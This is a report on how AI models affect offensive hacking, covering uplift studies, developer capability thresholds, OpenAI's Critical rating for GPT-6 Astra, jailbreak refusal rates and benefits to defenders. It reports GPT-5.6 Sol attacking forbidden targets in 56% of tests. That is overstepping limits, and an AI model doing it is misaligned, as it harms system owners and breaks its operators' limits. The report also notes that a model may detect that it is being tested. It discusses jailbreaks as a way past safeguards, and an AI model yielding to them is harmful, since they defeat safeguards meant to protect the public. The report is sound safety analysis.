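Four weeks later RAND published a very different result. In *AI agents put offensive cyber within reach of novices*, Sperisen, Aguirre and colleagues (2026) gave the same challenges to Claude Sonnet 4.6 and Opus 4.6, running as agents in Claude Code. The agents solved each challenge in under an hour, at a total cost of less than $20, whereas people in the earlier trial had eight hours. The researchers gave simple instructions that required no real security knowledge, and stepped in only when a process got stuck.

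In the trial, a person had to understand a chatbot's advice and carry it out, so the person's skill still limited the result. In the second study, the agent ran the commands itself, and the models were also newer. Because both changed at once, we cannot tell from these studies how much of the difference came from better models and how much from letting them act.

Sperisen and colleagues conclude that anyone who can install Claude Code could now solve these challenges. The inference is reasonable, but they didn't test it on novices. Their challenges also had no defenders, so the result does not show that a novice could break into a well-run company.

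The study also gives a reason to look beyond Mythos Preview, which drew attention that spring. The two models that solved RAND's challenges were weaker than Mythos Preview, but they mattered more to most would-be attackers because they were available to the public.

The evidence on who benefits most is mixed. NeuroGrid, a three-day competition with 36 challenges, had 120 teams using AI agents and 958 all-human teams. The teams with AI completed significantly more challenges, according to Help Net Security's *What happens when AI teams compete against human hackers*. But IT Brief New Zealand's *Agentic AI boosts elite cyber teams but hinders rookies* (2026) reports that experienced teams gained a lot while less skilled ones did worse, the opposite of the pattern in RAND's trial. The teams chose whether to use AI rather than being assigned at random, so those that used it may have differed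 in other ways. RAND's trial is better evidence of cause and effect, although the difference it found between novices and technical participants could be due to chance.

Uplift trials also go out of date quickly. RAND's ended in January 2026, before Anthropic released the models that solved all the trial's challenges. For *RCTs for Human-AI Evaluation*, Paskov, Wei and colleagues (2026) interviewed 16 people who run such trials. The paper describes two partial remedies, standard task libraries and carefully versioned test systems, which would make it easier to repeat a trial when better models appear.

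### How developers define a dangerous level of ability

Developers use test results to decide whether a model has crossed a capability threshold. The Frontier Model Forum collected its members' cyber thresholds as they stood in January 2026. Several mention zero-days, vulnerabilities that a product's maker does not yet know about.

| Developer | Threshold | What the model can do |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | High | Remove limits on the scale of cyber operations, by automating either complete attacks on reasonably hardened targets or the discovery and exploitation of useful vulnerabilities |
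| OpenAI | Critical | Without human help, find zero-days of every severity in many hardened, critical real systems and build working exploits for them; or, given only a broad goal, devise and carry out new kinds of complete attack on hardened targets |
| Anthropic | Cyber Operations | Significantly improve or automate sophisticated, destructive attacks, for example by finding new chains of zero-day exploits, writing complex malware or running large, hard-to-detect intrusions |
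| Google DeepMind | Cyber uplift level 1 | Help enough with high-impact attacks to add expected harm on a severe scale |

OpenAI's definitions mainly describe what a model can do. Google DeepMind's also require a judgement about how much harm would follow, which depends on attackers and defenders as well as the model. The same model could therefore cross one company's threshold but not the other's. If OpenAI rates its model Critical and a rival announces no such rating, OpenAI's model isn't necessarily better at hacking.

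Despite these differences, the Forum found that companies share a concern about models that let people with little expertise carry out sophisticated attacks, and about models that can carry out a complete attack by themselves. Nearly all also treat the discovery of zero-days as a major step. RAND's second study suggests that the two main concerns may merge, because a novice needs little expertise if an agent can carry out the whole attack.

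The Forum also notes that its members have not agreed on what "significant" help or "state of the art" security mean. It is unclear whether they should worry more about models that slightly help thousands of novices or models that greatly help one group. Most of the frameworks contain little about highly skilled, well-funded attackers, who may gain less from AI but could do the most damage.

A ranking informs these decisions only indirectly, because the best model could still be below a threshold, and several models could be above it. The Forum recommends using several tests and other kinds of evidence, since a single result is unlikely to be conclusive.

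### Why OpenAI rated GPT-6 Astra Critical

OpenAI had rated its earlier models, including GPT-5.6 Sol, no higher than High. On 7 August 2026, it announced in *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* that it could not rule out the Critical level for GPT-6 Astra. By 1 September, it had concluded that the model met the definition of Critical.

The most important evidence came from the model's attacks on a hardened browser and a hardened operating system. According to OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026), the model had the source code, web access and up to 64 helper agents. Human experts supervised it for safety but were not allowed to offer ideas or knowledge.

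The browser attack took 29 hours. The experts then found that this version of the browser lacked some of the protections in the official release. The model adapted its attack to the official release in another 12 hours. The attack on the operating system succeeded within 12 hours.

OpenAI's experts gave the model no technical help, so human guidance cannot explain why it succeeded here but not against Irregular's fully hardened targets. The source code and helper agents may have made OpenAI's task easier.

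OpenAI described complete attacks on only two products, and it is a matter of judgement whether that shows an ability to attack "many" hardened systems. GPT-6 Astra also succeeded at 10 of 22 challenges based on the kinds of software OpenAI uses internally, while GPT-5.6 Sol succeeded at one. OpenAI had retired the capture-the-flag test and CVE-Bench, which it once used to assess the High level, because its models had saturated them. Its decision therefore relied heavily on expert tests that outsiders cannot repeat.

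OpenAI released the model on 3 September despite the rating, less than four weeks after its first warning. Between the warning and the release, it encrypted the model's parameters, isolated its test systems and paused internal work that did not meet the new security rules. It also delayed parts of the model's development and release while it strengthened the safeguards.

Customers got a version with strict limits on hacking. A small group of testers got the advanced cyber features first, and OpenAI planned to extend them to approved defenders through its Daybreak Blue programme. Individuals who want to join must verify their identity and turn on stronger account security. According to Constantin, OpenAI gave GPT-6.2 Astra the same Critical rating in November.

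### What the safeguards stop

A jailbreak is a prompt written to get past a model's refusals. OpenAI reports that GPT-6 Astra refused 91.5% of the requests in its cyber jailbreak tests, compared with 59% for GPT-5.6 Sol. The share of requests not refused therefore fell from 41% to 8.5%, a reduction of about four fifths.

The comparison may make the newer model look more resistant to jailbreaks than it is because, according to the system card, OpenAI built its fixed set of jailbreak prompts to defeat earlier models. But half of the prompts came from an automated attacker that OpenAI had not used in training GPT-6 Astra, so the model had not simply learned to recognise that attacker's prompts.

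A low failure rate also gives limited protection against someone who keeps trying. If each attempt had an independent 8.5% chance of getting through, someone who tried eight times would have a slightly better than even chance of succeeding at least once. OpenAI therefore adds filters that can block an answer, and it restricts or bans accounts that show a pattern of misuse. The jailbreak percentages don't account for these measures, so they don't show how often a customer would succeed.

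OpenAI's tests of its programme for defenders come closer to showing what different customers can do. The table gives the share of tasks each model completed with ordinary access and with Daybreak Blue.

| Task | GPT-5.6 Sol, ordinary | GPT-5.6 Sol, Daybreak Blue | GPT-6 Astra, ordinary | GPT-6 Astra, Daybreak Blue |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Writing an exploit to prove that a flaw is real | 5% | 90% | 2.4% | 92% |
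| Attacking a system to test its defences | 8% | 66% | 7.4% | 76.9% |

With ordinary access, the stronger model completed slightly fewer tasks than its predecessor, although a gap this small could be due to chance. OpenAI's pre-release exploit results also reflect Daybreak Blue access, which most customers could not use. Even approved users face limits. In a separate test of a much wider range of cyber requests, GPT-6 Astra with Daybreak Blue fully completed only 3.5%.

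OpenAI also hired four outside companies to look for jailbreaks, and they found none severe enough to meet OpenAI's criteria. OpenAI's own searches did find new jailbreaks that produced help with exploits, and it added protections against them. This is good evidence that the safeguards make misuse harder, but not that they make it impossible.

Safeguards have other limits that such tests don't measure. The Frontier Model Forum notes that safety training changes a model's behaviour without removing the underlying ability, and that further training can undo that change. An attacker might also fake the credentials needed for trusted access, or already work for an approved company.

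Besides being misused, a model can attack something that nobody asked it to attack. After the Hugging Face break-in, OpenAI gave models very hard exploit tasks and placed tempting but forbidden targets nearby. GPT-5.6 Sol, without its usual safeguards, went after those targets in 56% of tests, and GPT-6 Astra never did. A more capable model can therefore be less likely to break the rules. However, OpenAI warns that Astra's lack of failures in these tests does not prove it is reliable elsewhere, partly because it may detect that it is being tested.

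### Is it enough to be no more capable than released models?

A developer may argue that a new model is safe to release because attackers can already use an equally capable one. The Frontier Model Forum suggests a related check, in which developers compare a new model with a reference model to see whether the new one is a material advance. Amazon's cyber threshold likewise counts only the help a model gives beyond what public research and tools offer.

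The case for this argument is that a model's risk depends on what its release changes. An attacker who already has an equally good tool gains little from a second one, while withholding the model may deprive defenders of its help. Restricting one model also does less good if several developers have models with the same ability. A commentary published by RUSI, a British defence think tank, makes this point about Mythos Preview. It mentions similar work by OpenAI and the Chinese company 360 Digital Security Group, and concludes that the ability is likely to spread.

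Two equally capable models may not be equally available to attackers. AISI found that Kimi K3.1 Pro performed about as well as Claude Mythos 5 did with its safeguards switched off, but customers cannot switch those safeguards off. Releasing Kimi's parameters therefore gave attackers new access to a level of ability that already existed.

It is also hard to show that one model is no more capable than another, because a few attempts can miss a large difference and the result can depend on the test.

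Small increases can also add up. Suppose testers cannot detect a difference of less than five points, and each new model scores four points higher than the last. No release would look more capable than the one before, but after five releases the score would have risen by 20 points. Comparing each model with a fixed reference or an absolute threshold avoids this problem.

Finally, the existing model may already be too dangerous to have been released. Releasing a second model could then make that mistake harder to correct, especially if the second model is open-weight. A developer can later restrict access to a closed model, but nobody can recall weights that people have downloaded.

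The argument is sound when the same attackers can already use the older model at a similar price and with similar safeguards, and when the tests are sensitive enough to detect a difference that matters. It then shows that the release adds little risk, but not that the total risk is acceptable.

### What defenders gain

Hacking skills are dual-use, so a high score can mean more protection as well as more danger. Defenders can write exploits to find out which of many reported flaws are real and urgent. Sperisen and colleagues point out that tests that measure only attack leave out these benefits.

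The surge in security fixes continued into the autumn. Richard Horne, head of the UK's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC), said the Linux kernel project had made more than a thousand security fixes in one month (Martin, 2026, *UK faces 'unprecedented rise' in cyberattacks in coming months, warns cyber chief*). Experts had still not seen a matching rise in attacks, but Horne warned that an unprecedented increase was possible in the coming months because AI can find old weaknesses that organisations have tolerated for years.

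Defenders can use AI for more than finding flaws. AISI's *Harnessing frontier AI for cyber defence*, written with the NCSC, lists three uses: strengthening systems, detecting and investigating threats, and automating the response to an attack.

It is uncertain whether attackers or defenders will gain more. *Tipping the Scales* (2025), a report from the Center for a New American Security, argues that high running costs could favour attackers, because a defender has to check every system while an attacker can spend the same money on one promising part. Falling costs weaken this argument. They help attackers too, but they make it more affordable for a company to check all its systems. Irregular estimated that GPT-6 Astra's cost per success was about a third of GPT-5.6 Sol's, assuming the same price per token.

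Defenders also have advantages that attackers usually lack. They can examine their own code and systems openly, and some get the strongest models before the public does. But the safeguards that slow attackers can also slow defenders. OpenAI expected the safeguards on GPT-6 Astra to interfere with legitimate security work more than it ultimately intended. The Frontier Model Forum says small organisations may struggle to meet the requirements for trusted access.

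A fix protects only the people who install it, and installing it quickly matters because models can turn a new fix into an exploit within hours. In an assessment of the period to 2027, the NCSC expected a divide between systems that keep pace with AI-enabled threats and a large number that do not.

On the day AISI published the Zero Energy results, the NCSC responded with *A major step change in AI's offensive cyber capability demands a response*. According to KBY Technologies' *NCSC AI Cyber Step Change*, the agency said the results did not prove that AI could reliably break into any hardened organisation. But it thought it "possible – perhaps likely" that the latest models could break into some British company networks, especially those that do not meet the NCSC's basic security standards.

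The agency's first priority is to disconnect anything that doesn't need to be online, then monitor the rest continuously and install security fixes within hours. The second is to replace or remove old internet-facing systems that nobody can scan, repair or monitor. Until then, their owners should assume an attacker may already be inside them. The third is to strengthen the rest of the network with passkeys or multi-factor authentication, tested backups and practice in responding to attacks.

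The NCSC also thinks risk assessments from 2025 or earlier are probably out of date. It expects defenders could detect attacks by the latest models, but detection helps only if someone responds before the attacker reaches their goal.
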